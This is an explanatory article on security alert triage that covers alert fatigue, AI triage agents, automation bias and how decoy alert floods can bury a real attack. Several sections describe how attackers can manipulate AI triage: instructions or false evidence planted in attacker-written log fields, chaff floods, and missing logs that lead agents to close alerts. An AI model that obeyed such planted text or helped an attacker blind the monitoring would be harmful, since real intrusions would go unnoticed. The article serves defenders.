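# Decoy flooding and misleading logs against AI-based security triage

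## How does security triage work, and where does AI come in?

Security triage means deciding which warnings about a computer system deserve attention. An organisation's computers keep logs of what happened on them, such as who logged in, which program started and which address a machine contacted. Logs and the other data that systems record about their own activity are called telemetry. Detection tools search the telemetry for signs of an attack and raise an alert when something matches. A person, or increasingly an AI model, then decides whether to close the alert, investigate it or escalate it to someone more senior.

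The security operations centre (SOC) is the team responsible for triage. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from an American not-for-profit research company, describes the SOC as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. Triage is only one of its jobs, but it is the one where the SOC can still miss an attack that its tools have detected. If the SOC closes the alert for a real attack, or never gets to it, the result is a lost attack, meaning one that the tools found but that has no open alert.

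### One suspicious login

Suppose someone remotely guesses passwords for an employee's account and gets in after several failed attempts. The login system records the time, username, source address and outcome of each attempt. No single record is strong evidence of an attack, because people often mistype their passwords.

The records go to a central log system, usually called a SIEM (security information and event management). According to the Australian Signals Directorate's official guidance for security teams, *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a SIEM collects logs from across the network in one place and applies rules and filters to them. Firewalls, laptops and login servers write logs in different formats and sometimes in different time zones, so the SIEM has to convert records to a common format and time zone before it can connect them.

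A detection rule then joins the separate attempts into one event. The software company Elastic publishes a rule for this case, *Multiple Logon Failure Followed by Logon Success*, which matches five failed network logins followed by a successful one from the same address to the same machine within five seconds. The SIEM runs the rule every five minutes, and a match produces a medium-severity alert. Most SOC work starts with an alert like this. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% of practitioners said that endpoint alerts (from software on individual computers) trigger a response from their team, 78% named automated SIEM alerts, and 63% named evidence that analysts found by hunting for threats.

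The alert now joins a queue. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou), a workshop paper from February 2026, describes how alerts are handled in a university SOC where researchers worked as entry-level analysts. Tier-1 analysts, who are students in this SOC, claim an alert, read its details, look up the addresses and domains involved, write down what they found and decide whether to close or escalate it. Tier-2 analysts, who have more access to internal systems and know the network better, take the escalated cases. A closed alert may get no further review (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, 2026), so the least experienced analysts may make the final decision on it.

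For the login alert, Elastic recommends checking whether the account has administrative privileges, whether the attempts came from the internet or from inside the network, and what other alerts involved the same user or machine in the past 48 hours. The analyst may also ask the account's owner about the attempts, and should rule out harmless explanations, such as an automated service whose password has expired. If none of them fits, the team responds by isolating the machine the attempts came from, resetting passwords and looking for whatever else the intruder touched. Some organisations automate part of this with a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform, which carries out prewritten steps when a given kind of event occurs.

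### Why most alerts are false

A true positive is an alert for a real attack, and a false positive is an alert set off by harmless activity. A false negative is an attack that produces no alert. Even a good detector usually produces more false positives than true positives, because harmless events far outnumber attacks and mistakenly flagging even a small fraction of them creates many false alerts.

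Take a network that records one million events, ten of them malicious. Its rules detect 90% of the malicious events and wrongly flag only 0.1% of the harmless ones. That gives 9 true alerts (90% of 10) and about 1,000 false ones (0.1% of 999,990), so the probability that a given alert is real is

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alert}) = \frac{9}{9 + 1000} \approx 0.9\%.$$

An analyst would open about 112 alerts for each real one. Rules that caught all ten malicious events would raise the share of alerts that are real to only 1%, while cutting the false-positive rate tenfold would raise it to about 8%. For half of the alerts to be real, the rules could flag no more than about one harmless event in 111,000.

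Axelsson made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), using an imagined small installation with a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson acknowledged that the starting probabilities were subjective, and the exact shares depend on them. But whenever attacks are this rare, the false-alarm rate largely determines how likely an alert is to be real.

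A false positive often comes from a rule that correctly matches a suspicious pattern, but the activity is legitimate in that particular organisation. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded telemetry through a SIEM and sampled 1,247 alerts, of which 1,022 were harmless. One rule, which matched successful logins to a mail server, produced 433 of the harmless alerts. Only local context can settle such cases, and gathering it takes time. In the university SOC, the researchers needed about 13 minutes per ticket by hand. At that pace, the 1,009 alerts in the worked example would take about 220 hours.

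Every SOC therefore has an alert budget, the number of alerts its reviewers can handle in a given time. Collecting less data would shrink the queue, but MITRE describes a trade-off between missing relevant evidence and overwhelming tools and analysts. The Australian Signals Directorate considers collecting too much data the more common mistake and warns that it can lead to "alert fatigue."

### How much authority the model gets

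Triage consists largely of reading, so language models are an obvious candidate for it. Systems differ greatly in what they allow the model to do with the information it reads.

In the most limited use, a model explains or summarises material for an analyst, who makes the decision. Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Singh and colleagues of more than 3,000 queries that SOC analysts sent to language models over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted explanations, scripts and summaries, and made the decisions themselves. An analyst can still check the original record, but has little reason to if the summary leaves out the important line.

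Some models have more authority and recommend a verdict. Banstola and colleagues built one such triage agent, which runs on the SOC's own computers to keep sensitive data in-house. It reads the ticket, plans an investigation, searches the SIEM, consults outside reputation services and internal device records, and drafts a report labeling the alert benign or malicious. An analyst reviews the draft and can send the agent back with further instructions.

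The researchers worked eight real tickets, each once by hand and once with the agent, and reported a time saving of about 40%. The saving depended heavily on which attempt came first. The four tickets they worked by hand first took a total of about 64 minutes by hand and 28 with the agent. The four they worked with the agent first took 40 minutes with the agent and 42 by hand. Whoever worked a ticket the second time already knew it, so the true saving is probably between these results. The researchers had also built the tool themselves, and they present the test only as evidence of feasibility.

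In one of their cases, an alert warned of an attack on a web server's database. The agent agreed, based on the alert's description and the poor reputation of the sender's address, and recommended isolating the machine and blocking the address. The analyst reviewing this verdict told the agent to look at the actual traffic, which was a request for an ordinary image whose file name had triggered the alert. The agent then changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

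The most autonomous agents close alerts or take other action without waiting for a person. One example is Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, which starts automatically when a supported alert appears. It resolves alerts it classifies as false positives, so only those it classifies as malicious stay open in the analysts' queue. It records its reasoning for every alert. The agent is generally available for emails that users report as suspicious, and in preview for some cloud and identity alerts. The identity alerts include password spraying (trying common passwords against many accounts), which is similar to the login example.

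Google Cloud also has a triage agent in general release. Google reported in June 2026 that the agent had investigated more than 5 million alerts and cut a typical 30-minute analysis to 60 seconds, according to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*. Neither figure measures the agent's errors. Google says analysts stay in control of "critical, high-impact actions" while the agent helps close alerts, but wrongly closing an alert about a real attack is also a high-impact action.

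False alarms can also do harm when the response is automated. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models grade an alert's risk and produce output that a SOAR platform can use directly. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a SOAR platform may isolate working systems and disrupt services if it mistakes normal behaviour for an attack.

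Tsegai and colleagues tested five common ways of organising an AI triage agent, and each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. Their own design, which has separate agents propose, challenge and judge each verdict, missed 3.1%, but it sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the others. These rates come from one recorded attack scenario, where two kinds of website scanning produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, so they shouldn't be read as error rates for commercial products. The misses occurred even though nobody was trying to mislead the agents.

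Many SOCs use AI, but most have not fully integrated it into their work. In Crowley's SANS survey of 444 practitioners, published in June 2026, 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined SOC workflow. In a separate survey of 536 practitioners, published that July, 27% said their AI deployment was in mature production (SANS, 2026). In the same survey, 63% reported significant shortcomings of AI in threat detection and response, up from 45% a year earlier. These figures don't distinguish assistants that draft summaries from agents that close alerts, so it is unclear how many SOCs let AI make the final decision.

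### Why logs are unusual input

Security logs exist to record hostile activity, and the people behind that activity write part of the record. A company that asks a language model to summarise these logs therefore can't assume that the writers were honest, as it usually can with its meeting notes.

In the login example, the system records the time and result itself, but the attempted username is whatever the intruder typed. The username is therefore an attacker-written field, meaning a part of a log record whose content an outsider chooses. A fixed detection rule can only compare that field with a pattern, but a language model receives the whole record as text, in the same form as its own instructions, and has to distinguish the record from the instructions.

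In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) argue that this makes logs different from the web pages and documents in which researchers had mostly studied the problem. An attacker has to get text into a page or document that a user will later retrieve, but the defender's own systems record text in logs by design. Pandey and Bhujang assume an attacker who can only send traffic to a public service, with no credentials, no access to the internal network and no control over the logging pipeline. Whether planted text changes a model's verdict is an empirical question, which a later section discusses.

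### Three ways to interfere

An attacker can interfere with triage by changing the number of alerts, the content of the records, or how complete the records are. These methods require different amounts of access.

Decoy flooding means deliberately causing many alerts so that defenders miss a real attack or reach it too late. It uses up the alert budget without impairing the detection rules. If an attacker caused another 1,000 false alerts in the worked example, the rules would still catch 90% of the malicious events and produce the same 9 true alerts, but the share of alerts that were real would fall from 0.9% to about 0.45%. The attacker only needs to cause activity that some rule flags. For internet-facing services, this can be done without an account. Rules that watch internal machines are generally harder to set off without a foothold inside the network.

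Misleading content works through what the records contain, regardless of how many there are. It can be indirect prompt injection, which places instructions in data that a language model will later read. It can also be false evidence, which gives no instructions but makes an attack look harmless or suggests a wrong cause. False evidence can fool a human analyst as well. The attacker needs the same access as Pandey and Bhujang's outsider, which is the ability to write a field that the system logs and that later reaches the model.

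Removing or altering records normally requires much more access, namely control of a machine that produces logs or of the pipeline that carries them. The Australian Signals Directorate describes attackers who modify or delete logs to hide their tracks, and recommends central collection partly because it protects logs from such tampering. Records can also be missing with no attacker involved. In the Directorate's example, the SIEM receives logs from only 10 of an organisation's 12 Active Directory servers, which manage accounts and logins on a Windows network. If one of the other two handled the suspicious login, no rule in the SIEM would detect it.

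Gaps matter particularly for AI triage because agents can treat an empty search as a reason to close an alert. Tsegai and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to dismiss an attack alert when their searches for surrounding activity returned no records. In those investigations, four of the five common approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Nobody had deleted anything in that experiment. An agent that closes an alert because a search came back empty cannot tell whether the search was badly chosen, a server was unconnected or a record was deleted.

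## What happens to analysts who face too many alerts?

Alert fatigue is a loss of attention and trust among people who handle too many alerts, most of which are harmless. People often cite it as a reason to hand triage to AI. Most of the evidence for alert fatigue comes from surveys and interviews in which analysts describe their own work, and few experiments measure how overload changes their decisions.

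In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. The researchers recruited participants through senior contacts at security organisations, so the sample isn't representative. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate for one SOC, not a measured rate.

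The interviews suggest that overload can lead analysts to dismiss alarms or to report too many of them. Some stop taking alarms seriously when they come without an explanation, and may not act on an ambiguous one. But analysts who monitor other companies' networks feel pressure to report almost anything suspicious, because a missed attack could make them look incompetent or bring a fine. Their customers then have to deal with the excess alarms.

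Alahmadi and colleagues also recall the 2013 breach at the American retailer Target, where intruders stole customers' card data. Target's new detection tool flagged the malware, and the company's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where the team took no action. This was a lost attack in the sense used here. Scepticism about the tool may have contributed, but we can't tell from a single breach how much of the failure was due to fatigue.

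### What practitioners call a false alarm

The interviewees used "false positive" both for false alarms, which have no security-related event behind them, and for benign triggers, which correctly match a rule but come from activity with a legitimate business reason. For example, one SOC received a flood of accurate alerts about outdated versions of Java because many of its customers still ran them. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most of the alarms that analysts call false are benign triggers.

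False alarms and benign triggers need different remedies. A better-written rule can remove false alarms, but removing benign triggers takes knowledge of the organisation, such as which machine runs the scheduled vulnerability scan. The distinction may also explain why SOC staff in earlier interviews by Kokulu and colleagues complained about the volume of alerts but did not consider false positives a major problem. They may have regarded most harmless alerts as correct.

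The line between benign triggers and false alarms is not always clear. One analyst described a customer that sold a table whose product name resembled a database command, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. Alahmadi and colleagues discuss this case under benign triggers, but it would fit their definition of a false alarm at least as well.

### Why published false-positive rates differ so much

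In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million alerts that a network monitoring tool raised between 2018 and 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an American research centre with a nine-person SOC. With help from two of the SOC's analysts, they also tried to establish the causes of the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022. Successful attacks accounted for 0.01% of these alerts, failed attempts for 27% and benign triggers for 49%. The researchers could not determine the cause of the remaining 24%.

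The same data can therefore support very different false-positive figures:

| What counts as a false positive | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Anything except a successful attack | 99.99% |
| Anything except a successful or failed attack | about 73% |
| Confirmed benign triggers only | about 49% |
| False alarms in the strict sense | at most about 24% |

The second row treats every unexplained alert as false, although some may be attacks the SOC missed. The last row is an upper limit for the same reason.

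Published figures also use different denominators. A detector's false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags, which was 0.1% in the earlier worked example, even though about 99% of the alerts were false. The number of alerts also depends on how a tool groups them. The research centre's tool merged scans of many machines into single alerts, and when Yang and colleagues separated them by target, the 14.4 million alerts became 49.5 million.

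The 0.01% figure is fragile because it rests on three attacks. One compromised database server produced 1,101 of the 1,114 attack alerts. Without that incident, there would have been 13 attack alerts among 14.4 million. The data also cover only network alerts from an unusually open research network, so a bank or a government department could have a very different mix of alerts.

Automatic blocking dealt with 45% of the alerts in the later period, which left about 13,800 a day. If all nine members of the SOC had spent an eight-hour day only on triage, they would have had about 19 seconds per alert, compared with the 13 minutes per ticket that Banstola and colleagues needed by hand. Even a well-rested team in this position can't examine every alert separately, so it has to group and filter them.

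High volume did not always hide the important alert. On the day someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, the monitoring tool raised 24,921 alerts. Only one concerned the mining, and the SOC still caught it. The team had written a rule for this behaviour after an earlier mining incident set off no alerts. More attentive triage would not have helped with four of the 11 successful attacks known from the full period, because they produced no useful network alert. The SOC learned of those four from users or other sources.

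Vendor surveys instead report the share of alerts that nobody handles. Vectra AI, which sells threat-detection tools, surveyed 1,450 security professionals in February 2026. They reported an average of almost 3,000 alerts a day, 63% of them unhandled, according to a Russian trade article by Antipov (2026), *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*. In an earlier Vectra survey, covered in Dark Reading's *SOC Teams*, the share of ignored alerts was 62%. Fuchs (2026) writes in the SANS paper *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that many organisations leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated.

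The two Vectra figures are respondents' estimates, published by a company with a commercial interest in the problem. A SOC that leaves 63% of its alerts unhandled is not necessarily missing 63% of its attacks, because some of those alerts may be duplicates or come from low-priority rules whose alerts nobody meant to read.

### How well analysts judge alerts

Analysts' accuracy is harder to study because researchers need real alerts with known causes and professionals with time to take part. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) accept that alert fatigue reduces efficiency, citing a review by Tariq and colleagues. But they searched 257 documents for studies that tested whether SOC analysts could explain their decisions and found only one, which had four participants.

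They then ran their own test with 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in the German-speaking region of Europe. The analysts had 30 minutes to judge six cases drawn from real alarms in their own SOC, using their normal tools but no AI. The researchers had classified four of the cases as false positives. The other two were real threats that security tools had already blocked. For each case, the analysts had to decide whether the alarm was true or false and explain why in their own words.

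The 12 analysts classified 60 of 72 cases correctly (83%) but adequately explained their decisions in only 22. That is 31% of all decisions and 39% of the explanations they wrote. The gap was widest for an alarm set off by developers' ordinary work, which 11 analysts correctly called false but only one could explain. All 12 recognised a scheduled vulnerability scan, and eight explained it properly, since the internal asset database identified the scanner.

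Analysts were slightly less accurate on the two real threats, giving 19 correct answers out of 24. Of the other five answers, four called the threat a false alarm and one was blank. That is too few decisions to estimate a miss rate, but it shows that analysts can dismiss a real threat even when they have the relevant records.

Many participants complained of missing information, although the logs or the asset database contained nearly everything they asked for. They struggled to find it quickly. One case involved more than 31,000 logged events, and others required the analyst to connect details from several fields. Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicted good explanations. The analysts who did best compared several fields and checked them against the asset database.

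Moosmann and colleagues conclude that the analysts often relied on intuition, but acknowledge that some may have known the reason and written it down badly. The participants had no incentive to do well, could not consult colleagues, and had only about five minutes per case. In the earlier four-person study by Kersten and colleagues, analysts took a median of ten minutes per alert and judged 36 of 40 correctly. The studies used different alerts, so the extra time may not explain the difference.

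Poor explanations matter even when the verdict is right. A colleague taking over the case can't tell which facts the analyst checked. An analyst who knows only that an alert "looks normal" also has little evidence to challenge an AI report that gives a plausible but wrong reason.

### Rare attacks and long shifts

*Cry Wolf* (2020), which presents a platform for experiments on security analysts, cites research showing that human operators perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are common. People tend to miss a larger share of events when those events are rare. Detection also tends to decline over a long watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

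Tiredness is only part of the explanation. An analyst who weighs evidence perfectly would also miss more attacks if they became rarer. Suppose $p$ is the share of alerts that are real, $C_{\text{false}}$ is the cost of a needless escalation, and $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of a missed attack. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, the analyst should escalate when

$$\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{attack})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{harmless})} > \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

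The left side is how strongly the evidence favours an attack, and the right side is how strongly it must do so to justify escalation. Suppose a missed attack does 100 times as much harm as a needless escalation. If 20% of alerts are real, the analyst should escalate unless the evidence favours a harmless explanation by at least 25 to 1. If only 0.01% are real, as in Yang and colleagues' data, the evidence has to favour an attack by about 100 to 1. Even a well-rested analyst will then not escalate real attacks that leave weaker evidence.

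The effect of rarity should therefore carry over to SOCs, but the effect of long watches applies less directly. In a typical vigilance task, the signal appears only briefly, whereas an alert stays in the queue and the analyst can search for more evidence or ask a colleague. This helps only if someone opens the alert in time and takes more than a quick look.

It is hard to tell from SOC records whether slow responses come from fatigue or staffing. Yang and colleagues found that more attacks began outside working hours than during them, but the SOC discovered most attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m. In the database attack, the first alert came at 3:44 a.m., and an analyst blocked the server at 7:11. The SOC runs around the clock with fewer people at night, so delays like this could occur even if everyone on duty were fully alert.

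Few experiments have tested analysts directly, and those with professional participants have mostly used short sessions with many real threats. Moosmann and colleagues' exercise lasted half an hour and a third of its cases were real threats, unlike a full shift in which almost everything is harmless. The 83% accuracy may therefore be higher than analysts would achieve in routine work, although the time limit and the ban on talking to colleagues could have lowered it.

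### What happens when an AI says an alert is safe

AI verdicts can reduce the number of alerts that need close attention, but they can also lead analysts to look less closely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In triage, the most dangerous error is usually a wrong "safe" verdict, because an analyst who accepts it closes the alert.

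Practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked over-reliance on language models as a greater risk than hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. One participant described the change as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Many still wanted to adopt the tools, citing competitive pressure.

Antipov's article opens with the claim that analysts missed three times as many attacks when an AI had told them "safe". This figure probably comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which reports a ratio of 2.7. Bono works at Microsoft and was testing Microsoft's own agent for emails that users report as phishing.

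The trial randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups. A control group of 52 triaged emails without AI. A group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and could read its reasons. The other 59 received a queue that the agent had sorted, with the emails it judged malicious first, but did not know that an AI was involved.

Each analyst judged 25 emails. The agent had made no mistakes on the emails in the study, so Bono planted two in each queue by labeling one malicious email "not malicious" and one harmless email "malicious." The analysts who saw the verdicts also saw a plausible justification for each. Bono told them that the agent's "malicious" verdicts were right about 80% of the time and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95%, which matched the rates in their queue.

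| Type of email | Analysts' result | With AI verdict | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, AI said "not malicious" | Missed the attack | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, AI said "not malicious" | Judged it harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, AI said "malicious" | Wrongly called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, AI said "malicious" | Caught the attack | 88% | 82% |

The first two differences were statistically significant, and the last two were not. Analysts were much more likely to agree with a "not malicious" verdict, whether it was right or wrong, but the trial found no clear evidence that they did the same with "malicious" verdicts. Each analyst saw only one planted "not malicious" error, so the headline result is about 26 misses among 56 people, compared with 9 among 52. This result covers only cases where the AI was wrong, so it does not mean that AI assistance triples the total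 number of missed attacks.

The order of the queue could also explain some of the difference. Analysts with AI verdicts always reached the wrongly cleared email after the five that the agent had marked malicious, while the control group saw it at a random position. The group with the sorted queue but no verdicts could help separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono's published comparison by type of error leaves that group out.

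Relying on the verdict may also have been reasonable. An email that the agent cleared had only a 5% chance of being malicious, compared with 20% for the whole queue, so by the same reasoning as before, analysts should have required stronger evidence before calling it an attack. For every 100 emails that the agent cleared, 95 of them harmless, Bono's rates imply about 20 fewer false alarms and 1.5 more missed attacks than without AI. That trade is worthwhile if a missed attack is less than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. The trial gave analysts four points for identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless email, so its scoring rewarded them for trusting the agent. A SOC that considers a missed attack hundreds of times worse than a false alarm should reject the trade.

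Bono recommends letting the agent close the emails it clears, because analysts will probably agree with it and so gain little from reviewing them. The analysts in the trial reviewed their whole queues, but Bono used their results to calculate what would happen if they saw only the emails marked malicious. With the original mix of emails and an agent that made no mistakes, they would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. However, analysts who reviewed malicious emails deliberately mislabeled "not malicious" caught 54% of these errors, all of which automatic closure would have missed.

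*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI assistant in a working SOC, also found that analysts were willing to overrule a "malicious" verdict. The assistant and the analysts reached opposite verdicts on seven tickets. In all seven, the assistant said malicious and the analyst said benign, although only one was a clear error by the assistant. No analyst overruled a "benign" verdict. This may be because the assistant was right every time it said benign or because the analysts missed its mistakes, and the disagreements alone don't show which.

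Over-reliance looks less common in some other fields. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). The rate was the same under time pressure, but the experts' errors appeared to be larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with military cadets on an identification task. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice.

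These percentages aren't directly comparable with Bono's. The 7% in the medical study, for example, is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. Participants in both studies also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas Bono's analysts saw the verdict from the start. Deciding first reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a review of this research. Explanations are less dependable, because they can increase over-reliance, and they reduce it only when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

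AI assistance can still improve analysts' work overall. Cloud Security Alliance's *A Benchmark Study of AI Agents in the SOC* (2025) tested a commercial product from Dropzone AI on simulated alerts, and analysts who used it were 22–29% more accurate and 45–61% faster. Analysts can be more accurate on average and still miss more of the alerts that the AI gets wrong. Asking them to decide before seeing the AI's answer might prevent some of those misses, but they would then have to do much of the investigation that the AI was meant to save them.

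## How can deliberate false alarms hide a real attack?

Ordinary activity already produces more alerts than many SOCs can read, and an attacker can add to them on purpose. MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, describes this tactic in its entry *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*. By that definition, an attacker floods an AI system with "chaff data" that increases the number of detections, and analysts then waste time reviewing and correcting the system's wrong conclusions. The entry also covers attackers who cause an AI agent's supervisor to waste time on many minor events or actions that need a person's approval.

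MITRE's definition covers only wasted time, whereas decoy flooding also involves a real attack that the attacker wants to hide. Both differ from MITRE's *Denial of AI Service*, which overloads the AI system's computing capacity. A triage agent could run normally during a chaff attack and still send its supervisors more cases than they can handle.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) has listed chaff data since 2021 and labels its maturity "Feasible". It labels indirect prompt injection "Demonstrated" and prompt injection in general "Realized". MITRE apparently considers chaff data a credible technique, but one supported by less evidence than planted instructions.

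### Tools built to cause false alarms

The idea is much older than AI triage. Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001) described "squealing", in which someone sets off false alarms at will by crafting network traffic to match an intrusion detector's rules. They presented their work as the first academic treatment of this weakness and kept the description general. They had already reported the weakness to the CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of software vulnerabilities, and to the US government's National Infrastructure Protection Center.

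The NIPC also issued an advisory about Stick, a program that automated such floods. According to a news story on the Information Security News mailing list, the advisory concerned RealSecure, a detector that Stick could disable. The group behind Stick described it as a stress test for detectors and offered to lend it to vendors, but did not plan to release it publicly soon. RealSecure's maker issued two fixes and pointed out that the attacker's bandwidth limits the size of the flood, according to another story on the same list.

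Giovanni, who wrote Stick, described its target in *Fun with Packets* as "the human processes that support intrusion detection" rather than the network itself. This shows what the tool was for, but it isn't evidence that criminals used it to cover a break-in.

Tedesco and Aickelin (2008), in *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, explain that a flood of false alarms can fill a detector's storage or exceed the rate at which it can report alerts. Even if the detector keeps up, the analyst may be unable to tell the real attacks from the false ones. More hardware can help with storage and speed, but they note that human analysts are harder to scale up.

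The developers of Snort, a free intrusion detector, responded to Stick and a similar tool by making false alarms harder to cause. Their new version could ignore traffic that did not belong to an established connection, so an attacker needed a machine on the network to take part in the exchange. Tedesco and Aickelin considered this a definite but incomplete improvement, because some protocols have no connections to check.

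### Incidents in which noise may have covered a theft

Writers cite three thefts of customer data as cases where attackers used a diversion. All three involved distributed denial of service (DDoS), in which many machines send a service more traffic than it can handle.

The first is the 2015 breach at Carphone Warehouse, a British phone retailer, where intruders may have taken the data of up to 2.4 million customers. The Telegraph, citing unnamed sources, reported that the attackers had used a traffic flood as a smokescreen. *Carphone Warehouse hackers ‘used traffic bombardment smokescreen’* (Dissent, 2015) reproduces the opening of that story. Infosecurity Magazine's *Carphone Warehouse Hackers May Have DDoS-ed Firm* more cautiously described the flood as "possibly" a distraction. Graham Cluley's *Did Carphone Warehouse hackers use a DDoS attack as camouflage?* called it equally possible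 that the hackers had not attempted this.

Radware, which sells DDoS protection, doesn't mention these doubts in its blog post *See Through the DDoS Smoke-Screen to Protect Sensitive Data*. The post presents the traffic flood as how the hackers stole the data. It also mentions the cloud provider Linode, which suffered more than 30 DDoS attacks that "appeared to be a ruse" to draw attention away from a breach of user accounts. The third case is the betting company 1win, which lost 96 million user records in late 2024. According to Nokia's *DDoS attacks*, that attack "reportedly" began with a traffic flood.

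In these accounts, the attackers' intent is inferred, apparently mostly from timing. But a company that often suffers floods may have one during a theft by coincidence, and different people may be responsible for the flood and the theft. Messages in which the attackers discuss the diversion, or proof that the same group controlled both operations, would be stronger evidence.

A traffic flood may also add few alerts to the queue that security analysts read, even though it keeps network staff busy restoring a service. The incidents make it plausible that attackers use diversions, but we can't infer from them how often attackers deliberately fill an alert queue.

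### What a flood does to the alert budget

Suppose a SOC can inspect 100 alerts a day and chooses them at random. One of the day's $N$ alerts comes from a real attack. The probability that the SOC inspects it is

$$P(\text{inspected}) = \frac{100}{N}.$$

With 200 alerts, the probability is 50%. If an attacker causes another 1,800 false alerts, it falls to 5%.

To get back to 50%, the SOC would have to inspect 1,000 alerts a day, ten times its capacity. If it instead read every alert in order of arrival, it would eventually reach the real one, but clearing all 2,000 would take 20 days, and by then the intruder may have finished.

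An attack that sets off several alerts is harder to bury, because the SOC has to find only one of them. Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, use a more general formula for this case. If the attack causes $s$ of the $N$ alerts and the SOC inspects $k$ at random, then

$$P(\text{at least one inspected}) = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-s}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

If an attack causes five alerts, the probability of finding at least one of them is 97% among 200 alerts and 23% among 2,000. The flood still helps the attacker, but less than when the attack causes only one alert.

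These figures assume that an analyst who opens the right alert will recognise the attack. Analysts sometimes dismiss real threats even without a flood, so the true chances of detecting the attack are lower.

### Grouping and rate limits

Many decoys resemble one another, so the SOC can group related alerts and inspect each group as a single case. Suppose the 1,800 decoys fall into ten groups of 180 and the original 200 alerts remain separate. The queue then has 210 items, and 100 random inspections have about a 48% chance of including the real alert. That is close to the 50% chance before the flood, and it requires no extra staff.

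Grouping works only if the real alert stays out of the groups. If it resembles the decoys closely enough to join one, the SOC has 209 items and about a 48% chance of opening the right group. That group contains 181 alerts, so if the analyst reads one at random and closes the whole group, the chance of seeing the real alert is only about 0.26%, roughly one-twentieth of the 5% chance without grouping.

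The analyst therefore needs to know how the alerts in a group differ. In the earlier login example, a group in which one attempt succeeded and the rest failed deserves a closer look, and a summary that gives only the number of attempts would hide the success. The analyst could also find it by reading every alert in the group, but then grouping would save no time.

Another way to reduce the volume is a rate limit, which caps how many alerts get through in a given period. One common method, the token bucket filter, adds tokens at a fixed rate and stores them up to a maximum. Each alert needs a token to pass, so a short burst gets through on stored tokens, but a long flood soon uses them up. In the example in *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013), the filter adds one token per second and stores up to ten. Dropping the excess alerts reduces the flood but makes the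 SOC more likely to miss a real attack.

Tedesco and Aickelin warn that a rate limit on its own can help an attacker by discarding the alert about the real attack. They combine it with an attack graph, a map of the known weaknesses in a network and the order in which an intruder could exploit them. Each step in the graph has its own limit, so a flood of alerts about one step can't use up the allowance for another. Alerts that don't fit any step have a separate limit for each detection rule. The system also counts the alerts it drops, so an analyst can still see that an alert occurred thousands of times.

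Tedesco and Aickelin tested the filters on a flood recorded at a hacking contest at the DEF CON security conference. The filters reduced their detector's alerts from 300,741 to 696, the logged data from about 475 megabytes to one, and the processing time by about 30%.

However, the test measured only volume and speed. It did not include a known attack hidden in the flood, so it doesn't show that the system would have kept the important alert. The system treats alerts as identical if they pass through the same filter. A real attack that matches the same step as the decoys may therefore only add one to the count, which is the same problem as with grouping.

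The limits also allowed far more alerts than people could read. After an initial burst, each filter let through up to two alerts per second, or 172,800 a day. This protects the detector and its storage, but a SOC that can inspect 100 alerts a day would need much stricter limits, which would also drop more real alerts.

### A model of interrupted attention

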